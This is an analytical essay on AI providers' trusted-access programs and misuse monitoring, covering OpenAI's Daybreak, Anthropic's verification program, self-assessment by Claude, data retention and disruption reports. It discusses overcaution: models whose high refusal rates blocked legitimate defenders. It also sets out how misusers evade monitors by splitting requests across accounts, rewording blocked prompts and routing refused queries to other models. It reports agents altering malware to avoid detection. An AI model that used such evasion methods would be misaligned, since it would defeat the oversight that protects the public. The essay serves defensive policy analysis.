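OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the company later added tiers for customers who prove more about their work. The scheme now sets the access rules for Daybreak, OpenAI's program for cyber defenders.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers, both open to individuals and organisations. Daybreak Blue offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the external safeguards that normally screen cyber requests. OpenAI recommends it to most defenders for work such as analysing malware and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security research, which in August was GPT-5.6-Cyber. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* already lists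 a GPT-6 Cyber in its benchmark results.

OpenAI continues to monitor customers after approving them and restricts them to approved uses. According to its *Trusted Access for Cyber*, customers may not resell their access or build it into products for others, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee access to the most permissive models.

Anthropic opened Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. In June it admitted about 150 more from more than fifteen countries, among them companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) also cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency received access.

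On October 6, 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing into the CVP, which had until then given vetted security teams less restricted Opus and Sonnet models. Each tier of the new program includes Claude Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it opens up | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised simulated attacks, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
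| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, reviewed with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Glasswing's members move to Specialized Access. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage are off limits in every tier.

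Access in biology is narrower. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets approved professionals use Mythos with biology safeguards designed for research and development, while all other safeguards stay on. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, by August the company had worked with the US government to enrol the first participants. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. Life scientists can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

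OpenAI's counterpart admits selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. Approved uses include vaccine development, diagnostics and computational biology. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company considers each institution's biosafety and security controls, among other things. On the application form, *Trusted access for biology research*, OpenAI asks whether the institution has channels for reporting misconduct and controls against insiders. Asking how an institution is run makes sense in a field where the main worry may be one member of a respectable laboratory.

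### What remains once a customer is in

Anthropic tested the cyber tiers with Opus 5.5 on ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that without CVP access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. That is practically the same as its 67.6% success rate without safeguards, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

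Ten challenges are a small sample, but they suggest that the classifiers would not have stopped a criminal with Red Team Access. Anthropic would have to rely on its vetting, later monitoring and the model's own refusals. Even in this tier, though, Anthropic doesn't go by the customer's identity alone. It still blocks some actions in real time, such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems.

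In OpenAI's tests, by contrast, the model's own training caused most of the refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login, with the usual safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, so removing the external safeguards made little difference. To serve vetted researchers, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3%, and researchers had complained that it kept refusing.

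OpenAI therefore needed a second model, whereas Anthropic gives vetted customers the same weights as everyone else. The low completion rates also show that safety training can have a large effect on ordinary requests. The test measured refusals and didn't include attempts to get around them.

OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse, and vetting customers doesn't help with misalignment. OpenAI encourages Daybreak customers to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the model carries them out.

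### Admitting the wrong people

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, considers an attacker who gains approval as a trusted customer or steals such a customer's key. Trusted customers were exempt from some safeguards. Anthropic thought this route unlikely because it vetted these customers by hand, monitored how they used the model and paid outside firms to look for leaked keys on black markets. The report presents this as a threat model and gives no data on how often such attacks happen.

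The risk grows with the number of users. If about 200 former Glasswing members each fill 25 places, 5,000 people will have the least restricted access. Suppose that thieves or disloyal insiders misuse one place in 1,000 each year. The expected number of misused places is then five, and the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{5000}\approx 99.3\%.$$

The rate is invented, but it would have to be about 100 times lower to bring that chance down to 5%. Stricter vetting at signup wouldn't help much with stolen accounts either, because a thief takes over an account that has already passed every check.

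Anthropic's policy in 2025 backed up the vetting of trusted users with other controls. It required the company to show that some combination of vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored records and incident response plans gave as much assurance as the safeguards it had removed.

The CVP currently requires customers to let Anthropic retain data so that it can look for misuse, unless they already have an exemption from retention for Claude Fable or Mythos. Anthropic plans to replace these exemptions with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that runs automated monitoring on records in the customer's own cloud storage. By default, any human review is left to the customer. This is better for privacy than sending everything to Anthropic, but less reassuring if the person misusing the model works for the customer.

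Nationality is also hard to establish, which is why Anthropic shut off Fable and Mythos for everyone in June 2026. Under the CVP guide, the organisation and the person applying go through verification, and an administrator then assigns access to colleagues. An order based on nationality might still be difficult to follow unless employers checked every user.

### Turning the wrong people away

Honest applicants have described problems on OpenAI's forum. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reports that the identity check succeeded but the application still failed, and that support staff couldn't escalate the case. Anthropic's program had verified the same person immediately. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi, a certified bug bounty hunter (someone who earns rewards for reporting vulnerabilities), describes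 an identity check that failed repeatedly. Another user in that thread had trouble on Windows and Android but not on iOS, which suggests a technical fault more than a judgement about the applicants.

Others were approved quickly. AppSec Santa (2026) describes how Claude blocked a researcher's work in the morning and Anthropic approved the same researcher that afternoon. A few personal accounts can't show how common either experience is.

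Some exclusions are deliberate. Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access, however good their record. The factors Anthropic lists for its decisions include an organisation's legal environment, the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic may therefore refuse a careful laboratory because of the country it works in. OpenAI's criteria include how much an applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which probably favours large, well-known organisations. A small biology laboratory without an OpenAI service agreement doesn't qualify for the company's life science program.

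Customers who qualify give up some privacy. An independent researcher may have to give a company their passport and a photo of their face, and let it keep records of sensitive security work.

### A private gatekeeper

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that these programs give AI companies new power over the security industry. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete on access to models. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant may apply again after seven days, but this isn't an independent appeal because the same company reviews the new application.

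The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points to a related gap at OpenAI. The company delayed GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking abilities and released GPT-5.6-Cyber three days later. Both decisions fell under its Preparedness Framework, which covers how capable a model is, but not who may use it.

Government involvement limits this private discretion but creates another difficulty. A foreign power company that wants to use Specialized Access to test its own grid needs a joint review by Anthropic and the US government.

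The blog post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* compares the CVP with the way banks check customers. Banks examine risky customers more closely, which resembles the CVP's higher tiers. They also establish what each customer normally does, so that unusual activity stands out. The comparison is weaker here, because a classifier that blocks an exploit applies a general rule to the request instead of comparing it with the customer's own history. A provider would need to watch accounts over time to do what banks do.

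The main reply to these objections is that defenders would have less access without vetting. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's generally available models block most cyber work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models in August. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that the company had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that had. Between April and July, Glasswing partners used the restricted models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems. Even a flawed selection was better for defenders if the alternative was to release the model to nobody.

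Exemptions may also protect the classifiers. Anthropic argued in 2025 that skilled people have less reason to look for jailbreaks if they can apply for permission instead. The argument depends on the application process being quick and fair, since wrongly refusing an expert gives them a reason to look for a jailbreak.

But the reply treats the general block as fixed, when the provider decides how much it covers. Anthropic redirected requests to find software vulnerabilities from Fable 5 to a weaker model. Since September, it has let anyone use Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits. Better classifiers had made vetting unnecessary for this part of the work.

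A provider can also limit what customers can do with the model instead of vetting them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 would power Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests patches for a person to review. The CVP also allows an approved firm to run Mythos for its clients if the clients receive only finished work and never prompt the model, though each service needs separate approval. This could help a small company that would never pass the checks itself, but not a researcher whose work consists of trying unusual things with the model.

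### Counting both kinds of mistake

Suppose that 10,000 people apply to a program and ten of them are criminals. If the vetting admits 10% of the criminals and refuses 5% of the honest applicants, it will admit one criminal on average and refuse about 500 honest people. A stricter check might halve the number of criminals admitted, to an average of 0.5, but double the number of honest people refused, to about 1,000. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm one criminal could do with the access and how much useful work the additional 500 honest people would have done, both of which differ between malware analysis and virology.

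Providers could estimate how often their vetting approves false applications by hiring outsiders to submit some. If none of 60 succeeded, the provider could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of similar attempts would. It would also need to record how many approved accounts it later removed for misuse, how long each had been active, and whether the customer, an employee or someone who had stolen access was responsible. These records would omit undetected misuse, so any false applicants who were approved should also test the provider's monitoring.

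To estimate how often honest applicants are refused, independent reviewers could take a random sample of rejected applications and spend more time on each. They should break down the results by country, field and size of organisation, because a low overall rate of wrongful refusal could hide the refusal of nearly every small laboratory. If the false applicants almost never got in and the reviewers found many honest people among those refused, a provider could safely admit more customers. If the false applicants often got Red Team Access and monitoring failed to catch them, identity checks would be too weak a substitute for the classifiers that this tier switches off.

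## Detecting misuse across an account's activity

A provider can learn something about a customer by vetting them when they apply, but after that it has to learn from how they use the model. A classifier that processes one request at a time captures very little of that use. A romance fraudster, for example, may ask for a dating profile, a translation and a warm reply to a lonely stranger. An honest person could ask for any of these, but hardly anyone honest needs to reply to 60 strangers in a week using a dozen different names.

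Davies and colleagues exploited the same limitation in fine-tuning. But the provider has more information than its classifier receives. It has the account's history, which may show that a customer asked about a company's staff on Monday and about its login page on Thursday. It knows when requests arrive, and a request every four seconds all night probably comes from a program. It also knows which card the customer paid with and which network addresses the requests came from. If 40 new accounts share a card, an address and nearly identical instructions, one person or group probably runs them all. When an account is stolen, the way it is used suddenly changes. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions attackers who took over business customers' credentials, and explains that such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

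Each of these clues is weak by itself. Colleagues share a network address, a university may pay for hundreds of accounts with one card, and many honest customers run programs at night.

### How weak signals add up

Suppose that a classifier flags 2% of honest requests and 10% of a misuser's requests. Over 50 requests, an honest user gets one flag on average and a misuser gets five. If each request has a probability $p$ of a flag, independently of the others, the chance of at least four flags is

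$$1-\sum_{j=0}^{3}\binom{50}{j}\,p^{\,j}\,(1-p)^{50-j}.$$

A rule of "four flags in 50 requests" catches about 75% of misusers and 1.8% of honest users.

Now suppose the misuser spreads the same 50 requests evenly over ten accounts. To trigger the rule, an account would need four flags in only five requests. The chance of this is 0.05% for each account, and the chance that it happens on at least one of the ten is about 0.5%. The misuser still produces about five flags in total, but they are on different accounts. If the provider recognises that the accounts belong together, it can add up the flags, and its chance of catching the misuser returns to 75%.

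Linking accounts can also lead a provider to suspect honest users. If it mistakes ten honest colleagues for one user, and each makes 50 requests, they will together receive ten flags on average and have a 99% chance of at least four. The threshold therefore has to rise with the number of requests. A provider should also want stronger evidence to close ten accounts than to close one.

A longer history makes the rule much more accurate. With 500 requests and a threshold of 25 flags, it would catch practically every misuser and fewer than one honest user in 10,000. This is a strong argument for keeping records, but it holds only if all honest users get flags at the same rate. A security tester whose legitimate work triggers the classifier 10% of the time has the same flag rate as the misuser in the example. The first rule would catch 75% of such testers, and the rule with the longer history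 would catch nearly all of them. To avoid this, a provider has to compare customers with others who do similar work, and it can use what it learned from vetting them to do so.

Even the 2% false positive rate is too high for automatic bans, because if one account in 1,000 belongs to a misuser, only about 4% of the accounts that reach four flags belong to misusers.

### From a flag to a decision

Account-level detection begins with signals such as a classifier's flag, an outside tip or an unusual payment. The provider then groups these signals by account, organisation or cluster of linked accounts. Anthropic groups its flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to its safety team, according to an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

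Such a team can't read everything. An account with 200 conversations of 10,000 tokens each has produced two million tokens. One solution is hierarchical summarisation, in which a language model summarises each conversation and then summarises the summaries. At 100 tokens per conversation, the summaries total 20,000 tokens, which a model can easily compare. The fraudster's 60 strangers may only become noticeable at this stage. But the model writes each summary before anyone knows what matters in the account as a whole, so it may leave out the detail that connects the conversations.

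Anthropic's Clio looks for patterns across many users. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) describes how it extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as its topic and the number of exchanges. It then groups similar conversations, gives each group a title and a summary, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy for analysts to explore. A group titled "generate misleading content for campaign fundraising emails" would get their attention. This lets analysts find misuse that nobody had thought to write a rule against. Clio protects users by anonymising and combining the data, so an analyst who finds a suspicious group still has to identify the accounts behind it. A lone attacker with an unusual request would probably not form a group.

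A reviewer who confirms misuse can warn the customer, restrict the account, close it or inform the police. The choice is harder when the customer is a company whose app runs on the model, because thousands of people may be using one account and closing it would cut them all off. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests that such companies restrict their users to a limited set of prompts or to questions about a fixed body of documents. Anthropic also offers these companies a free moderation filter. A company that follows this advice does some of the provider's monitoring, and can often tell its users apart when the provider can't.

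Being able to appeal matters more when a customer loses an account than when they lose one answer. The *Safeguards* section of Anthropic's help centre includes an article on warnings and appeals. It is hard to make appeals against account-level decisions fair because, as with rejected training files, a precise explanation would also help real misusers. An honest customer may therefore have to answer an accusation without knowing the evidence.

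### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude assess each conversation right after replying, as a new source of misuse signals (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, 2026). The system appends a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether there was a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and explains its assessment in a sentence. The user doesn't see any of this.

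The method adds little computation because Claude can reuse work it did while reading the conversation. A language model stores intermediate results for every token in what engineers call the KV cache, so that it needn't compute them again for each new token. A separate classifier would have to process the whole conversation from the start, while Claude has to process only the instruction and a few tokens of output. 凤凰网 puts the additional computation at less than 2%. The probes Anthropic uses for blocking need a similar amount, but they can't explain their scores.

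The same article describes how Anthropic trained Claude for this task. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the full safety rules to many conversations and wrote assessments for Claude to imitate. Anthropic calculated the training loss only on the assessments, so that Claude didn't learn to imitate the harmful material in the conversations. In a second stage, Anthropic used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for using the right format, recognising violations, naming the correct category and subcategory, noting refusals, and giving priorities close to the stronger model's.

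On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of those it classified as high priority, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is itself a language model prompted to judge conversations, so these percentages measure agreement between two systems that can both be wrong. Suppose the classifier recognises 80% of harmful conversations and self-assessment catches 78% of those. Self-assessment would then catch at least 62% of all harmful conversations, and up to 82% if it also caught every one that the classifier missed. The false-positive rate is uncertain for the same reason, since some of the conversations counted as false positives may be misuse that the classifier missed. If the classifier resembles the model that Claude learned from, Claude and the classifier may also make the same mistakes,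 which would count as successes.

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. This is better evidence that self-assessment is useful than the 78% figure, because it doesn't depend on the stronger classifier being right. However, it doesn't show how much misuse both methods miss.

Larger models are also better at self-assessment. 凤凰网 reports that, in a test of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, again at a false-positive rate of 1%. In another test, Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, and detection of the missing kind hardly fell. This suggests that Claude applies a general understanding of harm, which would help it detect kinds of misuse that nobody has labelled yet.

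The obvious objection to self-assessment is that the model is reviewing its own work. In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O'Shei (2026) points out that small moderation models can't reason well enough to understand a complicated conversation, but are isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate. A prompt that gets Claude to help may also lead it to judge that helping was acceptable. O'Shei therefore expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that the model's reasoning can't override.

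Anthropic's results give the objection some support. When its researchers tried using self-assessment to block requests, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网. The article attributes this to attackers seeing which requests get blocked and rewording them. Anthropic therefore uses the method only for monitoring. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* confirms that a flag doesn't block anything and that the existing real-time safeguards still handle blocking. Attackers who get no reaction can't easily tell whether a conversation was flagged. They can learn something from an eventual ban, but later and much less precisely.

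### Defences that remember earlier requests

Judging a whole conversation, as self-assessment does, is much better than judging a single request. But the 78% and the 94% do not cover misuse in which every conversation looks harmless, because the stronger classifier would have missed it too. A defence has to take earlier conversations into account to detect such misuse.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), by Brown and colleagues, calls such defences stateful. A stateful defence keeps a buffer of a user's past requests and replies, and blocks the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse. The paper builds a benchmark to test how well such defences detect attacks within one session and across several. Each task in it has to meet three conditions:

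- A weak model can do no better on it than random guessing.
- Strong models with safety training refuse it.
- A strong model that never refuses can solve it.

The conditions make it possible to measure how much a misuser gains from the strong model. If someone with access to a weak model and a well-guarded strong one does better than chance, the strong model must have helped, even though it would have refused the task itself. A good defence removes this gain without hindering honest users. The benchmark assumes that the provider can follow each user under a stable identifier. But attackers may switch accounts, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, so a stateful defence, like a count of flags, depends on linking a user's activity across accounts.

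*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment that can test how much context matters. In one arm, a monitor sees only one of the assistant's messages and rates how harmful it is. In two others, the monitor sees the whole transcript up to that point. All the monitors rate the same conversations message by message, so researchers can compare ratings made with and without context.

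The benchmark's instructions also distinguish between judging the intention behind the user's tasks and judging the assistant's latest action. If a customer asks for ransomware and the model refuses, the model has done nothing wrong, but the provider should still flag the customer. A monitor that judges only the model's actions would miss this customer, however often they asked. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by having Claude record the harmful request and the refusal separately.

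Reading the full history every time is expensive. If a monitor reads all earlier requests again whenever a new one arrives, and every request has the same length, then for $n$ requests it processes

$$\frac{1+2+\dots+n}{n}=\frac{n+1}{2}$$

times as much text as a monitor that reads each request once. With 50 requests this is 25.5 times as much. The cache that makes self-assessment cheap covers only the current conversation, so it doesn't solve this. A provider can instead store flags and summaries and look at the full text only when they add up to something suspicious, at the risk of missing misuse that raised no flags.

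### Keeping the conversations

All of these methods need records, but many business customers had chosen Anthropic or its competitors on the condition that the provider kept none. Under zero data retention, the provider deletes a customer's prompts and the model's replies after processing them. Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable public model in June 2026, when it introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5. It argued that analysing each interaction and discarding it immediately isn't enough. It also says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission.

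Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. This limits what account-level detection can find. If a misuser sends 50 requests over five months, a 30-day window contains about ten of them, and the chance of four flags among ten requests is 1.3%. Keeping just the flags for longer would solve this while storing far less personal data, but the provider couldn't reread the deleted conversations if it later had a better classifier or a new suspicion.

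A failure at Anthropic shows why it is useful to be able to search past conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms through which contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so any system that counted flags would have found nothing. But Anthropic still had the conversations. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the company later used Claude Sonnet 5 to scan them, then checked 62 high-risk conversations by hand and found no case in which the model had given an attacker usable help. This is reassuring only to the extent that the scan can be trusted. If Anthropic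 had kept conversations for only 30 days, it could have searched only about a tenth of the period.

The drawback is that the provider holds a month of its customers' most sensitive work, including legal advice, unpublished financial results and reports on drug safety. Rules in some industries also restrict who may read such material, so a customer might break them by letting Anthropic's staff review a flagged conversation.

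OpenAI faces the same conflict. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it began testing Private Safety Processing with some customers in August. The system looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying prompts or replies. The data can stay on infrastructure the customer controls, or OpenAI can store it under encryption keys the customer holds. OpenAI told Axios that the risks of more capable models often show only over time, which is also Anthropic's reason for keeping records. Google's paper on its Gemini probes covers how to classify prompts, but not how the company combines flags from one account.

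### When the customer reviews the flags

Anthropic announced its own compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), alongside Fable 5.1 in September, after working on it with more than 100 customers. Monitoring is still compulsory, as The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* stresses, but the records stay in the customer's own cloud. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the earlier 30-day retention rule still applies to subscribers outside the enterprise plans who use models of this class.

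EFS entered public beta on November 23, 2026. Its automated monitor checks a rolling window of a customer's traffic for signs of stolen credentials and of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. When it detects a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case. Abdullahi describes this in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* as a report with the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team reads the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, which expects a response within seven days. Anthropic receives metadata about the monitoring but can't read the prompts or replies.

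Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, presents the system as a way for zero-retention customers to notice misuse spread over many requests. Abdullahi lists several parts of their Claude use that it doesn't cover, including uploaded files, batch job results and session data from Anthropic-hosted agents. The last is a notable gap because agents can do a great deal in one session. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" also applies to metadata and safety signals. These can be sensitive too, since repeated biology flags from a drug company may hint at what it is working on.

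Customer review is probably an improvement when a thief has stolen a bank employee's key. The bank's security team wants to catch the thief, knows what the employee normally does and can ask the employee. It is probably also an improvement when the employee is dishonest, as long as they aren't on the team that reviews the flags.

Sending the Safety Case to the customer works much less well if the customer is the misuser. A firm that uses Claude to attack others would receive the case about its own attack, call the activity an authorised test and close the case. It would also learn that the monitor had flagged its activity. Anthropic runs self-assessment silently to try to keep attackers from getting this feedback.

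Anthropic might still become suspicious of a customer who dismisses every case, but how suspicious it should be depends on how many cases are usually real. If half of them are, an honest customer would have about one chance in a million of finding 20 false alarms in a row. If only 10% are real, the chance is

$$0.9^{20}\approx 12\%,$$

and a dismissive customer looks much like an honest one with a poor monitor. Without the transcripts, Anthropic can't tell the two apart. It could make an independent reviewer a condition of access for customers with many cases, which would preserve most of the privacy.

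Linking also becomes harder. An attacker who uses keys stolen from three companies splits the evidence among their clouds. Each security team may see too little to worry about, and Anthropic's staff can't compare the transcripts. The automated monitor's ability to compare activity across customers is therefore as important as its ability to detect misuse within one.

Until EFS was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers, including large banks and other regulated companies, zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It had called this arrangement insufficient. Accepting it may have been reasonable, because such companies have their own security teams and are unlikely to have been set up for crime. But Anthropic could no longer review what these customers did, so it was relying on its choice of customers.

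## What developers' disruption reports show

Providers monitor accounts privately, so outsiders learn about the results mainly from disruption reports, in which a developer describes misuse it found and stopped on its service. Unlike bounties and laboratory tests, these reports concern real misusers.

### Who publishes, and what a case contains

OpenAI has published disruption reports since February 2024 and had covered more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Its latest report is dated October 8, 2026. It also publishes single cases between reports. *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026) describes one published in August, in which Russian accounts used a fake "sovereignty" index to spread pro-Russian narratives.

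Google published an analysis in January 2025 and updated it that November with Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). It published further editions in February and May 2026. The lead item on Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, appears to be the newest. The reports draw on misuse of Gemini, Google's own research and the work of Mandiant, the Google team that helps companies after a break-in, so they also cover attackers who used other firms' tools.

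Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025, and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* on September 10, 2026. In July 2026, Microsoft's threat intelligence team described a method of stealing data that it calls CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic's September report covers a group that used this method while working with Claude.

A typical case describes who seems to be behind the accounts, what they asked the model for, what they did with the answers and how the company responded. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, has seven named cases: two scams, four covert influence operations and one case of "virtual targeting". Many of Anthropic's cases end with indicators of compromise, such as web domains and network addresses, that other defenders can look for in their records. Both companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs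 from Category One, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six.

### Anthropic's report of September 2026

Anthropic disrupted the operations in this report between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation. The operators used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models.

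That would be strong evidence for the safeguards on those models if misusers had had as much opportunity to use them as to use Opus. But Fable was publicly available for only a little over two of the nine months, and Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected organisations. Suppose that Fable would have accounted for a share $s$ of the cases if its safeguards had been no better than those of other models. The chance that none of $n$ independent cases involves Fable is then

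$$(1-s)^n.$$

With 30 cases, this probability is 21% if $s$ is 5% and 0.1% if $s$ is 20%. Nobody can tell which value of $s$ is closer to the truth without knowing how much people used each model. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse of Fable.

One case is more direct evidence that classifiers limit what misusers can do. A researcher in a region that Anthropic doesn't serve spent several weeks planning experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. All of the messages went to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic attributes this to its biological classifiers, which didn't stop the work but apparently kept it away from the models that could have helped most. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

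### An espionage operation

Anthropic tracks a hacking group as GTG-20006 and considers its identity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The group used AI at every stage, from gathering information on targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents modified it until it was no longer detected. Human operators intervened mostly to refine these automated workflows.

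By the time Anthropic reported on it, the group had targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It had copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stolen the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It had also taken mail from at least eight organisations and stolen more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

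Anthropic says it disrupted every cyber operation in the report, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. It doesn't explain how it detected this group or how long the group had been using Claude. The operators spent several days just analysing the stolen vision system, so Anthropic evidently didn't stop them at the first suspicious request.

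### A grant application for virus research

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help writing a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Such research can help develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute.

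The classifier had blocked all the related exchanges, but this combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from regions where Anthropic offers no service. The platform hid the content of their requests by using a service with zero data retention. Its developers had also built a fallback to a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

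Anthropic banned all the accounts involved, worked with partners to take down the networks that had carried the traffic, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks the platform's developers were using new subscriptions under new identities, and Claude wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models. Claude also helped edit papers from the chikungunya project, and Anthropic infers from this that the research had gone beyond a proposal.

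The classifier blocked the request, and the investigation revealed much more than that request. But the ban held for only a few days, while Greenblatt and Shlegeris assume in their calculation that catching an attempt once ends it.

In two other cases, researchers redesigned toxins or built tools for optimising them, and the classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, but these researchers were studying new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic banned them for using Claude from unsupported regions. It concludes that a classifier can't reliably detect intent in such work, and that the most capable biology models belong in trusted access programs. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier described the same problem with phishing emails.

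### Comparison with November 2025 and with OpenAI

In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that had used Claude for autonomous attacks. According to the certification company AI CERTs, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps. AI CERTs adds that some unnamed researchers urged caution because there had been little independent validation. The percentage also depends on how steps are counted, since scanning 1,000 machines could count as one step or 1,000.

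By September 2026 Anthropic had gone from finding this way of working in a single campaign to finding it among every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. Some of them used attack software that anyone can download. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the software stole. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable and novel, so they don't show how common such attacks have become.

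OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 10, 2026) covers two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China and were used for persuasion rather than hacking. One produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices, and the other criticised American tariffs and technology policy. The model refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. OpenAI found little engagement with most of the posts and no evidence that the data-centre campaign had shifted public opinion. The report describes the content in detail but doesn't give the number of accounts, how long they were active or what led to their discovery.

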